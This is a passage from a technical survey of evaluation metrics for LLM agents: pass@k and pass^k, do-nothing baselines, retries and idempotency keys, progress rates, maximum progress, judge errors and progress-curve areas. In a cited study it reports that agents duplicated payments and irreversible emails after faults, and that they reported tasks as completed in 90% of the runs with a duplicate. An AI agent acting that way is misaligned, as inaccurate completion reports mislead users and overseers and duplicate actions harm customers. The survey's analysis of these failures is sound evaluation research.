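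Pass@k rises towards 1 as k grows on any task the agent can ever solve, so the paper proposes Cover@τ instead, the share of tasks on which p is at least a threshold τ. The random program would score zero at any threshold above 3.3%. Across five kinds of mathematics task, the original model succeeded at least 20% of the time on 14.9% of problems, and at least 80% of the time on only 1.1%.

Few agent tasks have just 30 possible outcomes. A customer-service agent is unlikely to book the right flight for the right passenger by accident. Tasks with a yes-or-no decision are easier to pass by chance. An agent that approves or refuses refunds at random has a pass@5 of 97% but a pass^5 of only 3%, so pass^k is a useful check for these tasks.

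Pass^k does not filter out unearned passes that an agent can repeat on every attempt. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested an agent that does nothing on τ-bench. Some τ-bench customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. The do-nothing agent passed 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks. It passes the same tasks every time, so its pass@k and pass^k equal these rates at every k.

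Running a do-nothing agent on a benchmark before comparing real agents takes little effort. *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark for tool use, reports that such an agent passed none of its 397 validation tasks. This means an agent can't pass those tasks by doing nothing, although it could still find other ways to pass without doing the work.

### Attempts that cannot be undone

An evaluator can reset the database after every trial, but an airline cannot do the same after its agent refunds the wrong customer. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) says that an agent's wrong action may have permanent effects, whereas a user can notice a chatbot's wrong answer and ignore it.

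Let h be the chance that a failed attempt does permanent harm, and suppose the user stops at the first success or the first harm. The earlier verifier formula then gives the chance of succeeding without harm, with a = p and s = p + h(1 − p). If p is 0.6 and h is 0.5, the chance of succeeding without harm within three attempts is 74%, while pass@3 is 94%. If every failure does permanent harm, the chance is 60% however many attempts the user allows, so pass@1 is the right measure. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) also judges destructive tasks by the first failure, since a retry cannot undo a leaked password.

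A retry can do harm even when the earlier attempt seemed to fail. If a payment request times out, the agent does not know whether the payment went through. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) points out that retrying may pay the bill twice, while stopping may leave it unpaid. Many services let the agent attach an idempotency key, a label that tells the service to carry out repeated requests only once, but the agent must reuse the original key. When the instructions also contained a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in only 10 of 40 decisions. When the instructions called the extra key an "Alternative key string", it did so in 39 of 40. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 were correct in all 40.

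*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) measured duplicate actions after faults of this kind. With no special recovery method, agents built on GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash produced duplicates in 20% to 26% of the runs with a fault. In another experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. Agents were no more careful with emails and comments, which they could not take back. A grader that only checks whether the payment exists would pass many of these runs.

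*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents made far fewer duplicates when they checked the system's state before retrying. Some risk remains because a request may still be in progress when the agent checks. In the exactly-once experiment, a perfect check of the current state lowered GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate only from 20% to 18%. A policy that could also see requests in progress lowered it to 12%, which the paper treats as the best any agent could do from its side of the connection.

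### Limits, reruns and retries

An agent's p depends on how many turns and tokens, and how much time, it has for each attempt. The simplest case in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* has one intermediate state, from which each step succeeds with probability μ or fails for good with probability ε. The chance of success within d steps is

[μ / (μ + ε)] · [1 − (1 − μ − ε)^d]

With μ = 0.06 and ε = 0.02, the agent solves the task 42% of the time within 10 steps, 69% within 30 steps and 75% with no limit. Its pass@3 is 81% under the 10-step limit and 97% under the 30-step limit, so two evaluators who chose different limits could correctly report different figures for the same agent.

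Three attempts of 10 steps use no more steps than one attempt of 30 but succeed more often (81% against 69%), because a restart gives the agent another chance after a fatal error. These figures come from a model in which the agent can succeed from the first step. A real agent may need 15 steps to read the relevant files, in which case all three 10-step attempts would fail. To compare pass@k with a single attempt, one needs to know the total budget as well as k.

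Computer resources also affect scores. In the infrastructure experiments, Anthropic ran the same model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six memory and processor settings. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes and made no clear difference to the score. Beyond that, it let the agent solve tasks in new ways, such as installing large software packages that would otherwise have exhausted the memory. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the settings match. Bahrami and colleagues report their limits, which were 1,000 steps and six hours per attempt. A token limit can also change which agent ranks first.

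Rules for rerunning trials can add attempts that k does not count. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with personal files, reruns a trial if it times out or gives no usable answer, but keeps wrong answers as failures. The paper discloses this rule, which is reasonable when the testing equipment is at fault. But if the agent is slow, the rerun gives it an extra attempt. An agent that succeeds in 50% of trials, times out in 20% and answers wrongly in 30% would score 60% if the evaluator reran each timeout once.

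Many agents also retry within a trial, using what they learned from the failure, whereas pass@k describes independent restarts. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* tested an agent that had to choose a suitable tool from a list with distractors. The agent scored 0.50 with no retry, 0.57 with one plain retry, and 0.63 when the retry excluded the tool it had already tried. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success on every task, one plain retry would have raised the score to 0.75. The agent probably chose the same wrong tool again on many tasks. It scored 0.70 when it had two retries and could see the results of earlier calls, but the additional retry may account for part of that gain.

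Feedback does not always help. Gupta compared a simple agent with one that reflects on its failures before retrying. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 injected faults, and the reflective one from 35 of 52. With so few faults, chance could explain the difference, but the result gives no reason to assume reflection improves recovery.

When an agent has retries built in, an evaluator should count the whole retry loop, including its feedback, as one trial. Pass@k then describes k fresh starts of that loop. If the evaluator counted each retry as a separate trial, n would include attempts that depend on one another, and the estimator would be biased.

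## Partial progress and the best of several trials

Pass@k gives no credit for partial work. An airline agent that finds the reservation, declines the forbidden change and then gets stuck scores the same as one that never finds the reservation. On a benchmark where agents rarely finish a task, most agents score close to zero, so the success rate barely distinguishes them. Scoring each trial by its progress captures more of the differences between agents. Evaluators can then average the progress over all trials, or use the best trial for each task, as pass@k does.

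### Dividing a task into subgoals

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced a *progress rate* for language-model agents and wrote subgoals by hand for most of their tasks. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, the agent must open the fridge, take the egg, clean it at the sink and put it in the microwave. A program checks each state of the environment against the subgoals. Progress at step t is the best match so far:

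progress(t) = max over states s_0, …, s_t of (1/G) Σ_j f(s, j)

Here G is the number of subgoals, and f(s, j) is 1 if state s satisfies subgoal j and 0 otherwise. An agent that has only opened the fridge has a progress score of 0.25. Because the formula takes a maximum over past states, progress never falls, even if the agent later undoes its work. For tasks without clear steps, such as editing a spreadsheet, Ma and colleagues measured how closely the current state matched the correct one.

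To test the metric, four of the paper's authors rated 60 trials for each of eight kinds of task without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 for every kind of task. The raters had helped design the benchmark, so outsiders' ratings might match the progress rate less closely.

Progress rates can separate agents whose success rates are nearly the same. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B, finished only 3.9% and 2.1% of tasks, but their progress rates were 24.6% and 18.9%. Success rates showed the larger difference on online shopping tasks, where GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B had similar progress rates (76.5% and 73.3%) but finished 39.0% and 21.9% of the tasks. Much of the progress on those tasks must be easy to make.

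Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, extended the idea to conversations between an agent and a simulated user. They wrote each subgoal as a *grading note*, a short statement such as "Agent should enable Wifi". A language model acting as judge reads the record of the trial and decides whether the agent achieved that subgoal. Progress is the share of notes it marks as achieved:

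progress = (1/G) Σ_j J(j)

where J(j) is 1 if the judge accepts subgoal j and 0 if it does not. The judge can give different answers on different readings, so Chong and colleagues ran it several times on each subgoal and took the majority vote.

This method is easy to apply to new benchmarks because it needs no access to the agent's database. But as Chong and colleagues acknowledge, the judge cannot detect a failure that leaves no sign in the record. If a booking tool reports success but saves nothing, the judge will probably accept the booking.

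### From pass@k to maximum progress

Let g_il be the final progress of trial l on task i, and suppose an evaluator runs exactly k trials of each of M tasks. If success means achieving every subgoal, pass@k is the average over tasks of the best result, with each result counted as 0 or 1:

pass@k = (1/M) Σ_i max_l [g_il = 1]

The square brackets equal 1 when the condition inside them is true and 0 otherwise. Chong and colleagues first relax this definition by accepting any trial whose progress reaches a threshold θ:

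thresholded pass@k = (1/M) Σ_i max_l [g_il ≥ θ]

A threshold still discards information, because with θ = 0.75 a trial at 0.7 counts for no more than a trial at zero. They therefore remove the brackets and keep the progress itself:

maximum progress at k = (1/M) Σ_i max_l g_il

Maximum progress is the average of thresholded pass@k over all thresholds between 0 and 1. For example, a best trial that scores 0.6 passes every threshold up to 0.6, which is 60% of them.

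*Mean progress* averages progress over the trials instead of taking the maximum. Chong and colleagues write it as MeanProg@k, where k is only the number of trials they ran. Running more trials makes the estimate more precise without changing its expected value.

Thresholds are common in practice, and their effect is not always obvious. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, split 300 agent tasks into 2,159 checks, about seven per task, and counted a trial as passed if its score exceeded 0.75. The score is

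safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Completion is the weighted result of the task's checks, and robustness measures recovery from faults that the evaluators inject. They injected none in the main experiments, so robustness was 1 in every trial. A trial without a safety violation therefore got 0.2 from robustness and needed a completion of only about 0.69 to pass.

Ye and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80, and the ranking of the models by pass^3 changed little. Its rank correlation with the original ranking stayed at 0.89 or above, where 1 means the two are identical. Giving completion and robustness equal weight changed the pass^3 ranking more, with a correlation of 0.78. This reweighting lowers the completion needed for a pass from 69% to 50%, so it is partly a change of threshold.

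The number of subgoals also affects how strict a pass threshold is. If a trial passes at 0.75 or above, an agent must achieve every subgoal of a three-part task but can miss one in a four-part task.

### Estimating the best of k from n trials

With more than k trials, an evaluator can average the best score over every subset of k trials, as with pass@k. Suppose the flight change has five subgoals: find the reservation, decline the forbidden change, get the customer's confirmation, cancel the booking and make the new one. In four trials, the agent scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. There are six pairs of trials. The best score is 0.4 in three of them and 1.0 in the other three, so the expected best of two is 0.7.

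Sorting the scores makes it unnecessary to list the subsets. Let g_(i) be the i-th smallest of the n scores for one task. For this trial to be the best in a subset of k, the other k − 1 members must come from the i − 1 trials below it, and there are C(i − 1, k − 1) ways to choose them. The estimate is

Σ_{i=k}^{n} [C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)] · g_(i)

The sum starts at k because the best of any k trials always ranks k-th or higher. For the best of two, the weights on the four sorted scores are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the weighted sum is again 0.7. Tied scores can be sorted in any order without changing the total.

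For scores of 0 and 1, the formula reduces to the pass@k estimator. If c trials succeed, the n − c zeros come first and contribute nothing. The weights over all n positions add up to 1, and the weights on the zeros add up to C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the share of subsets that contain only failures. This leaves

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for the successes. The same reduction gives the estimate of thresholded pass@k, with c as the number of trials that reach the threshold. The table applies the formulas to the four scores.

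| k | pass@k (all five subgoals) | Thresholded pass@k (θ = 0.4) | Maximum progress at k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At k = 1, maximum progress equals mean progress, 0.5. At k = 4, it is 1.0, entirely because of the one successful trial. If that trial had scored 0.4 instead, mean progress would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.35, but estimated maximum progress at k = 4 would have fallen from 1.0 to 0.4.

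### Earlier uses of the expected maximum

The same quantity appeared in research on training models, where the trials were training runs with different settings. Researchers often reported only their best run, without saying how many they had tried. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected best of n runs as a curve over n. They trained two kinds of text classifier, logistic regression and a neural network, with 50 random settings each. Logistic regression, the simpler method, had the better expected best result for up to about 10 runs, after which the neural network was better.

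Their estimator was a plug-in formula. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this formula is too low on average and derived the unbiased version above. For the four flight-change scores, the plug-in formula gives 0.65 for the best of two and 0.81 for the best of four, while the unbiased version gives 0.70 and 1.0.

Tang and colleagues also tested the common method of calculating confidence intervals by resampling the observed runs many times. With 50 runs, the 95% intervals contained the true best-of-20 value only about 70% of the time. Resampling cannot produce a score higher than the best one observed, so it represents the top of the distribution poorly.

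In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) found that the unbiased estimator varied more than the plug-in formula and had a larger average squared error. They also compared two models by drawing small samples from 100 real training runs of each. When they used 15 to 30 runs per model to estimate the best result from that many runs, they chose the worse model more often with the unbiased estimator than with the plug-in formula.

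That comparison set k equal to n, where the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed. As with pass^k, running more than k trials is safer than switching to the plug-in formula. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) proves that no unbiased estimator exists, even for pass@k, if n is smaller than k.

Walder and Karkhanis derived the general estimator to train models on it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring every attempt separately improves the average attempt but can make the attempts too similar. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a coding model this way, using the share of tests passed as the score. On one benchmark, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, while pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. They proposed training instead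 on the expected best of k scores, which they call max@k. This is the same as maximum progress, with tests in place of subgoals.

A toy problem from Walder and Karkhanis shows how scoring only the best attempt changes how a model should behave. The model chooses a target and outputs a random number around it. The score rises as the number approaches 1 and drops to zero beyond it. When only one attempt counts, the model should aim well below 1 to avoid overshooting. When the best of many counts, it should aim closer to 1, because overshoots do not lower the score as long as one attempt lands just below 1. Maximum progress likewise favours an agent that takes risks, and its bad trials do not show in the score.

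### Trial counts and easy tasks

Adding a trial can raise the best score but never lower it, so maximum progress can't be interpreted without k, the number of trials. Suppose an agent completes a task in 10% of trials and stops halfway in the rest. Its expected mean progress is 0.55 for any number of trials, but its expected maximum progress is 0.78 at k = 8 and 0.94 at k = 20.

Chong and colleagues used 20 trials per task on one benchmark and 8 on another. Their comparisons between agents on the same benchmark are fair in this respect, but scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable. An evaluator could remove the difference in k by using the 20 trials to estimate the expected best of 8, but the tasks would still differ.

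A large k also pushes scores towards the top of the scale, as it does with pass@k. On the easy airline tasks in Chong and colleagues' experiments, five of six agents working with an expert user had a maximum progress of 1.00, although their mean progress ranged from 0.65 to 0.95. A smaller k or harder tasks would leave more room for differences between agents.

### Judge errors under a maximum

Taking the best trial also selects for judging mistakes that favour the agent. Suppose an agent achieves the same four of five subgoals in every trial, so its true progress is always 0.8. The judge wrongly accepts the fifth subgoal in 5% of trials and makes no other errors.

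| | True value | Measured at k = 1 | Measured at k = 8 | Measured at k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean progress | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Maximum progress | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| pass@k | 0% | 5% | 34% | 64% |

If the judge wrongly rejects a subgoal in one trial, another trial can still supply the full score, so these errors do not cancel out the effect of wrongly accepted subgoals.

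Statisticians have studied the same effect in choosing the best of several options from noisy measurements. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that the highest of several unbiased estimates is, on average, at least as high as the highest true value. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) adds that the bias is especially large when the true values are nearly equal. Repeated trials of one agent on one task often end at the same true progress, as in the example, so judge errors can greatly inflate maximum progress. Real differences between trials can also raise the maximum, but that isn't a bias, because the metric is supposed to include them.

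A majority vote removes much of the problem if the judge's errors are independent. With three votes, the 5% error rate falls to 0.7%, and the false pass@20 in the example falls from 64% to about 14%. But voting does not help if the judge misreads a record the same way every time. Ye and colleagues gave a judge model the full transcripts and the grading code, and it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their main grading system had found. It missed the same 12 when they added the services' logs to its input.

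Chong and colleagues compared their judge's majority votes with human labels in eight small checks, each covering 27 to 42 subgoals. Agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The researchers counted cases the human rater found ambiguous as agreement, which makes the judge look somewhat better. Kappa also combines false acceptances with false rejections, while the maximum score over trials is mainly sensitive to false acceptances. Checking the best-scoring trial of each task by hand would be more useful, because it would catch the errors that raised the score and require reading one trial per task instead of all 8 or 20.

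### What a subgoal is worth

Averaging the subgoals treats them as equally important. In the flight change, looking up the reservation counts as much as making the new booking. If the evaluator split the lookup into asking for the reservation number and retrieving the record, every unfinished trial that got that far would score higher, even though the agent had done nothing more.

Partial progress can leave the customer worse off. An agent that cancels the old booking and then fails to make the new one scores 0.8, but the customer has no flight. An agent that stops after declining the forbidden change scores 0.4 but leaves the original booking intact. Maximum progress would select the first trial as the better one.

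Weights can reflect some of these differences. Ye and colleagues weighted each check by its importance and set the whole score to zero if the agent took a forbidden action. Someone still has to choose the weights, and readers need to see them to interpret a score such as 0.8. Publishing the full success rate beside the progress score also helps, because the success rate does not depend on how the evaluator divided up the task.

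### Finding the best trial

As with pass@k, a user benefits from the best of k trials only if they can tell which one it is. Bagirov and colleagues assume that the user can run the tests on every program and keep the one that passes most, but an airline customer has no grading notes to compare conversations with. Partial scores make the choice even harder, because the customer can easily recognise a finished booking but may need the evaluator's checklist to tell a trial that scored 0.6 from one that scored 0.4.

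A user who picks a trial at random can expect the mean progress, while one who always recognises the best trial can expect the maximum. For two attempts at the flight change, the mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.7.

Developers can use maximum progress without solving this problem. If none of 20 trials gets past a particular subgoal, they can check that subgoal for a possible cause, such as a missing tool or a faulty grading note. They should also keep the result for each subgoal, because maximum progress reflects only the best single trial. If one trial achieves the first three of five subgoals and another achieves the last two, the agent has achieved every subgoal at least once, but its maximum progress is still 0.6.

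## Area under the progress curve

Maximum progress measures how far the best trial got, but not how quickly. The area under the progress curve (AUC) depends on both, so if two trials end at the same progress, the faster one has the larger area.

The idea is older than language-model agents. Computer scientists have studied *anytime algorithms* since at least 1988. A user can interrupt such an algorithm at any moment and get an answer, which improves the longer the algorithm runs. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models that have a limited number of reasoning tokens. In reinforcement learning, researchers plot an agent's reward against the amount of training, and the area under this learning curve is larger for agents that learn quickly. A progress curve has a similar shape but usually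 covers a single trial, during which the model is not trained.

### Computing one area

Let p(t) be the agent's progress after turn t, and let T be the largest number of turns the evaluator allows. A turn is one exchange between the customer and the agent, and it can include several tool calls. Dividing the area by T gives the average progress over the whole budget, which lies between 0 and 1:

AUC = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ p(t) dt

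Suppose the flight change has five subgoals and a limit of ten turns, and the agent finishes in turn 6.

| Turn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines, so the area between two consecutive turns is the average of their progress values. The first six turns contribute 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.9. Progress then stays at 1.0 for the four unused turns, which add 4.0. The total is 6.9, and dividing by 10 gives an AUC of 0.69.

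If the evaluator left out the unused turns but still divided by 10, the score would fall to 0.29, and the agent could raise it by chatting with the customer for four more turns. Carrying the final progress forward to turn 10 removes this penalty for finishing early.

The straight lines matter less. They give credit for a subgoal before the end of the turn in which the agent achieves it. Holding progress constant until each turn ends lowers the area from 0.69 to 0.64. The difference is always half the final progress divided by T, so it shrinks as the budget grows.

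An AUC combines how much the agent achieved with how soon. A trial that reached 0.2 in turn 1 and 0.8 in turn 2, then got stuck, would score 0.70, slightly more than the trial that finished the task. *SkillGen* (Ding, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports an area from 0 to 1 beside the progress rate and the success rate, which makes it easier to separate the amount of progress from its timing. With one small model, its method had a progress rate of 68.0% and an area of 0.464 on household tasks, compared with 50.0% and 0.158 on navigation tasks. The area is about 68% of the final progress on the household tasks and 32% on the navigation tasks, so progress on the navigation tasks came much later in the trials.

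### How the published scores are scaled

Chong and colleagues define AUC as the unscaled area under the progress curve from 0 to T, with straight lines between turns. Their airline tasks had a limit of 15 turns, so this area could be nearly 15, but their published scores all lie between 0 and 1. The paper's appendix defines the maximum over several trials without mentioning any scaling.

The scores themselves suggest what the calculation was. On one airline task, an agent that finished in turn 1 has an AUC of 1.0, and an agent that finished in turn 2 has 0.982. Starting at turn 0 and dividing by 15 would give the first agent 0.967, because its progress would have to climb from zero during turn 1. Starting at turn 1 and dividing by 14 gives exactly 1.0. For the second agent, it gives (0.75 + 13)/14 = 0.982 if that agent had done half of the task by the end of turn 1. Chong and colleagues therefore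 probably used

AUC = [1/(T − 1)] ∫₁ᵀ p(t) dt

with the final progress carried forward to turn 15. Under this formula, the ten-turn trial above scores 0.76 instead of 0.69. Anyone comparing an AUC with a published one needs to check where the curve starts.

### When progress is undone or comes too early

The definition also assumes that an agent cannot undo a subgoal it has achieved. This assumption is reasonable for finding a reservation, but an agent can make a booking and then cancel it by mistake. Suppose the agent in the ten-turn trial finishes in turn 6 and cancels the new booking in turn 7. If the evaluator keeps the highest progress so far, the AUC is still 0.69. If the evaluator lets the curve fall to 0.8, the AUC is 0.62. Neither number makes it clear that the customer has no flight, so the evaluator also has to check the final state.

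Keeping the highest value can make judging errors worse. To draw the curve, a judge must assess the record after every turn, not just at the end. This gives it more chances to wrongly accept a subgoal, and one false acceptance would raise the rest of the curve.

Chong and colleagues argue that early progress is valuable in tasks such as navigation and web browsing, where finding the right room or page narrows the remaining search. It is less clearly valuable when an agent should ask questions first. In one task from ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, the user wanted to find a reminder. Agents built on Mistral Nemo and GPT-5 reached the same final progress in the same number of turns. The Mistral Nemo agent called its tools in the first turn and then asked for clarification, and its AUC was 0.88. The GPT-5 agent asked first, and its AUC was 0.61. Searching through reminders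 too soon does little harm, but in the flight change, an agent that cancels the old booking before confirming the customer's wishes would also get a higher AUC than a more careful one.

Chong and colleagues found that agents had lower AUCs when the simulated user gave vague or incomplete instructions, because the agents needed more turns to get the details.

### Progress per turn

For tasks in which early progress has no special value, Chong and colleagues propose progress per turn (PPT). If an agent takes m turns to reach its final progress, PPT is the average gain over those turns:

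PPT = (1/m) Σ_{t=0}^{m−1} [p(t + 1) − p(t)] = p(m)/m

PPT depends only on the final progress and the number of turns, because the intermediate values cancel. In the paper's example, an agent has to book a flight and a hotel, in either order. Two agents that finish in the same number of turns get the same PPT, even if one starts with the booking that has more subgoals.

PPT becomes misleading when trials end at different levels of progress. In one trial in the table, the agent does half of the task in the first turn and then gets stuck, while in the other it finishes the task at a steady rate. The AUCs use a 15-turn limit and start at turn 1.

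| Trial | Final progress | Turns to reach it | PPT | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the task, then stuck | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whole task | 1.0 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

The incomplete trial has twice the PPT of the complete one. It would keep that score even if the agent spent the next 14 turns without making progress, because m counts only the turns up to the last gain. If the agent finished the task in turn 4, its PPT would fall from 0.50 to 0.25.

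The same reversal appears in the published scores for the airline task above, when the user gave vague instructions. Mistral Nemo had the higher PPT (0.25 against 0.125), and GPT-4o mini had the higher AUC (0.714 against 0.482). These scores fit Mistral Nemo doing half of the task in two turns and getting no further, and GPT-4o mini finishing in turn 8. Chong and colleagues interpret a similar pattern in the averages to mean that GPT-4o mini improved quickly and then levelled off. On this task, however, GPT-4o mini appears to have progressed more slowly than Mistral Nemo but got further.

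PPT is most useful for comparing trials that reach the same final progress. Among trials that finish the task, PPT equals one divided by the number of turns, so an evaluator could report the number of turns directly.

### Choosing the budget and the axis

The choice of T can determine which agent has the larger area. Suppose agent A reaches 0.6 progress in turn 1 and then gets stuck, while agent B gains 0.1 per turn and finishes in turn 10. The table gives their AUCs, measured from turn 0.

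| Agent | T = 10 | T = 15 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick, then stuck | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| B: slow and complete | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Agent A leads if the budget is shorter than about 12 turns, and agent B leads if it is longer. With a long budget, most of the area comes after both agents have stopped advancing, so the AUC approaches the final progress. With a short budget, the AUC mostly measures the opening turns.

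This kind of reversal requires the two curves to cross because, as Chong and colleagues point out, an agent whose progress is ahead throughout has the larger area. Plotting the curves therefore shows whether a ranking depends on T. An evaluator who has run trials with a 20-turn limit can calculate the areas for shorter budgets without rerunning them.

The turn limit also affects how much a delay lowers the score. With the scaling that Chong and colleagues appear to use, finishing a task one turn later lowers the score by up to 1/14 on the airline tasks, which had a 15-turn limit, and by up to 1/7 on ToolSandbox, which had an eight-turn limit. An AUC of 0.9 therefore means different things on the two benchmarks.

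Changing the horizontal axis can reverse a ranking even when the curves never cross. Suppose agent C finishes a task in 4 turns of 60 seconds each, and agent D finishes it in 8 turns of 15 seconds each, both progressing at a steady rate. Over a budget of 16 turns, agent C scores 0.875 and agent D scores 0.75. Over a budget of 480 seconds, agent C scores 0.75 and agent D scores 0.875. Turns are a sensible axis if the customer has to reply after each one, and seconds are better if the customer is only waiting. Tokens are closer to what the developer pays for.

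### Variants with other axes and budgets

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured areas over both steps and time. They tested BeliefWeaver, a system that helps agents recover from mistakes in command-line tasks. The agent works in rounds, and the system keeps a round's changes only if they improve the score. The score stays constant during a round, so the curve is a staircase. If round k takes n_k steps and leaves a score of q_k, and the agent takes N steps in K rounds, then

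Step-AUC = [Σ_k n_k q_{k−1} + (H − N) q_K] / H

The first term assigns each round the score from before it began. The second extends the final score from step N to the horizon H.

For each task, the step budget H is the largest number of steps taken by any method in the comparison. Adding a slow method can therefore raise H for all the others and reverse their ranking, just as changing T from 10 to 20 reversed the ranking of agents A and B. Fixing H before the experiment would avoid this.

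Time-AUC measures progress against time in seconds, up to a fixed limit for each task, and also carries the last score forward. It counts the time used by the agent that carries out the work, but not by the separate controller that plans repairs. BeliefWeaver's controller made about 33 requests per task, while the ordinary agent had no controller, so Time-AUC understates how long someone would wait for BeliefWeaver's results. The ordinary agent scored 26.7 out of 100 on Step-AUC and 46.8 on Time-AUC, so the two scales are not interchangeable. Some methods also rank differently on the two metrics, though the gaps between their scores are much smaller than the margins of error.

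*TIDE* (2026) draws one curve for a whole benchmark. P_t is the share of tasks the agent has solved within t turns, and the *area under variation* (AUV) is

AUV = (1/t_max) Σ_{t=0}^{t_max−1} (P_t + P_{t+1})/2

where t_max is a turn limit chosen for each environment. A task solved in turn s contributes 1 − (s − 0.5)/t_max to the average, and an unsolved task contributes nothing, whether the agent gave up early or used every turn. AUV is therefore the success rate with a deduction for slow successes, and it gives no credit for partial progress. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7% of a set of household tasks, but their AUVs were 0.590 and 0.629. From the formula, their successes took about 27% and 22% of the turn limit on average.

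Asking for more information and repeating a failed action both produce a flat stretch in the curve, so a low area alone does not show why an agent was slow. To help tell these two behaviors apart, *TIDE* also reports a *loop ratio*, the share of actions in which the agent repeats a cycle it has just completed, such as moving back and forth between the same two squares. One small model spent 32% of its actions this way in a grid-navigation game.

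### Variants that keep the best result so far

Zhang and colleagues use tokens as the axis. They cut a model's reasoning off at a series of budgets b_1 to b_T and ask for an answer based on what remains. Q_t is the average quality of the answers at budget b_t, and Q*_t is the highest average at any budget up to that point. Their Anytime Index is

Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} [(Q*_t + Q*_{t+1})/2] · (b_{t+1} − b_t) / [(b_T − b_1) · Q_max]

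where Q_max is the best score across all the methods compared. The budgets run from 100 to 800 tokens for trip planning and from 200 to 1,600 for mathematics and science questions. If the model finishes reasoning before a cut-off, there is nothing to remove, so stopping early carries no direct penalty.

Using Q* hides any decline in quality. On a set of expert-level science questions, GPT-oss-20B had an average accuracy of 43.5% over all budgets but only 28.4% at the largest budget. Its Anytime Index was 58.2 out of 100. A user could benefit from the earlier, better answers only by knowing when to stop the model.

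The best result so far is a more natural measure when an agent can keep everything it has found. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had language models choose chemistry and biology experiments in ten rounds. A chemist who has found a good reaction still has it after a disappointing round. All the models had the same ten rounds, so early stopping was not an issue. Akke and colleagues then scaled each area using two baselines:

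scaled area = (AUC − AUC_random) / (AUC_best statistical − AUC_random)

Choosing experiments at random scores 0, and the best conventional statistical method scores 1. A language model scores above 1 if it beats that method and below 0 if it does worse than random.

This scaling adjusts for differences in difficulty between datasets. It preserves the order of two agents on any one dataset but can change their order on average, because small differences count for more on datasets where the baselines are close together. The invented example below has one dataset with baselines close together and one with baselines far apart.

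| | Random | Best statistical method | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area on dataset 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Area on dataset 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Average area | 0.500 | 0.775 | 0.715 | 0.675 |
| Average scaled area | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Scaling increases agent B's lead on the second dataset from 0.02 to 0.4, which outweighs agent A's lead on the first, even though A's lead was larger before scaling. Dividing by Q_max in the Anytime Index can have a similar effect on averages over several benchmarks.

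The table compares the conventions. For Chong and colleagues, the treatment of early stopping is inferred from their scores.

| Measure | What the curve shows | Axis and horizon | After an early stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (Chong and colleagues) | Progress in one trial | Turns, up to 15 or 8 | Final progress carried forward |
| Step-AUC (Wu and colleagues) | Score of the work kept so far | Steps, up to the most used by any method | Last score carried forward |
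| Time-AUC (Wu and colleagues) | Score of the work kept so far | Seconds, up to a fixed limit | Last score carried forward |
| AUV (*TIDE*) | Share of tasks solved | Turns, up to a limit for each environment | Solved tasks still count, unsolved tasks add nothing |
| Anytime Index (Zhang and colleagues) | Highest average quality so far | Reasoning tokens, up to 800 or 1,600 | Complete reasoning used |
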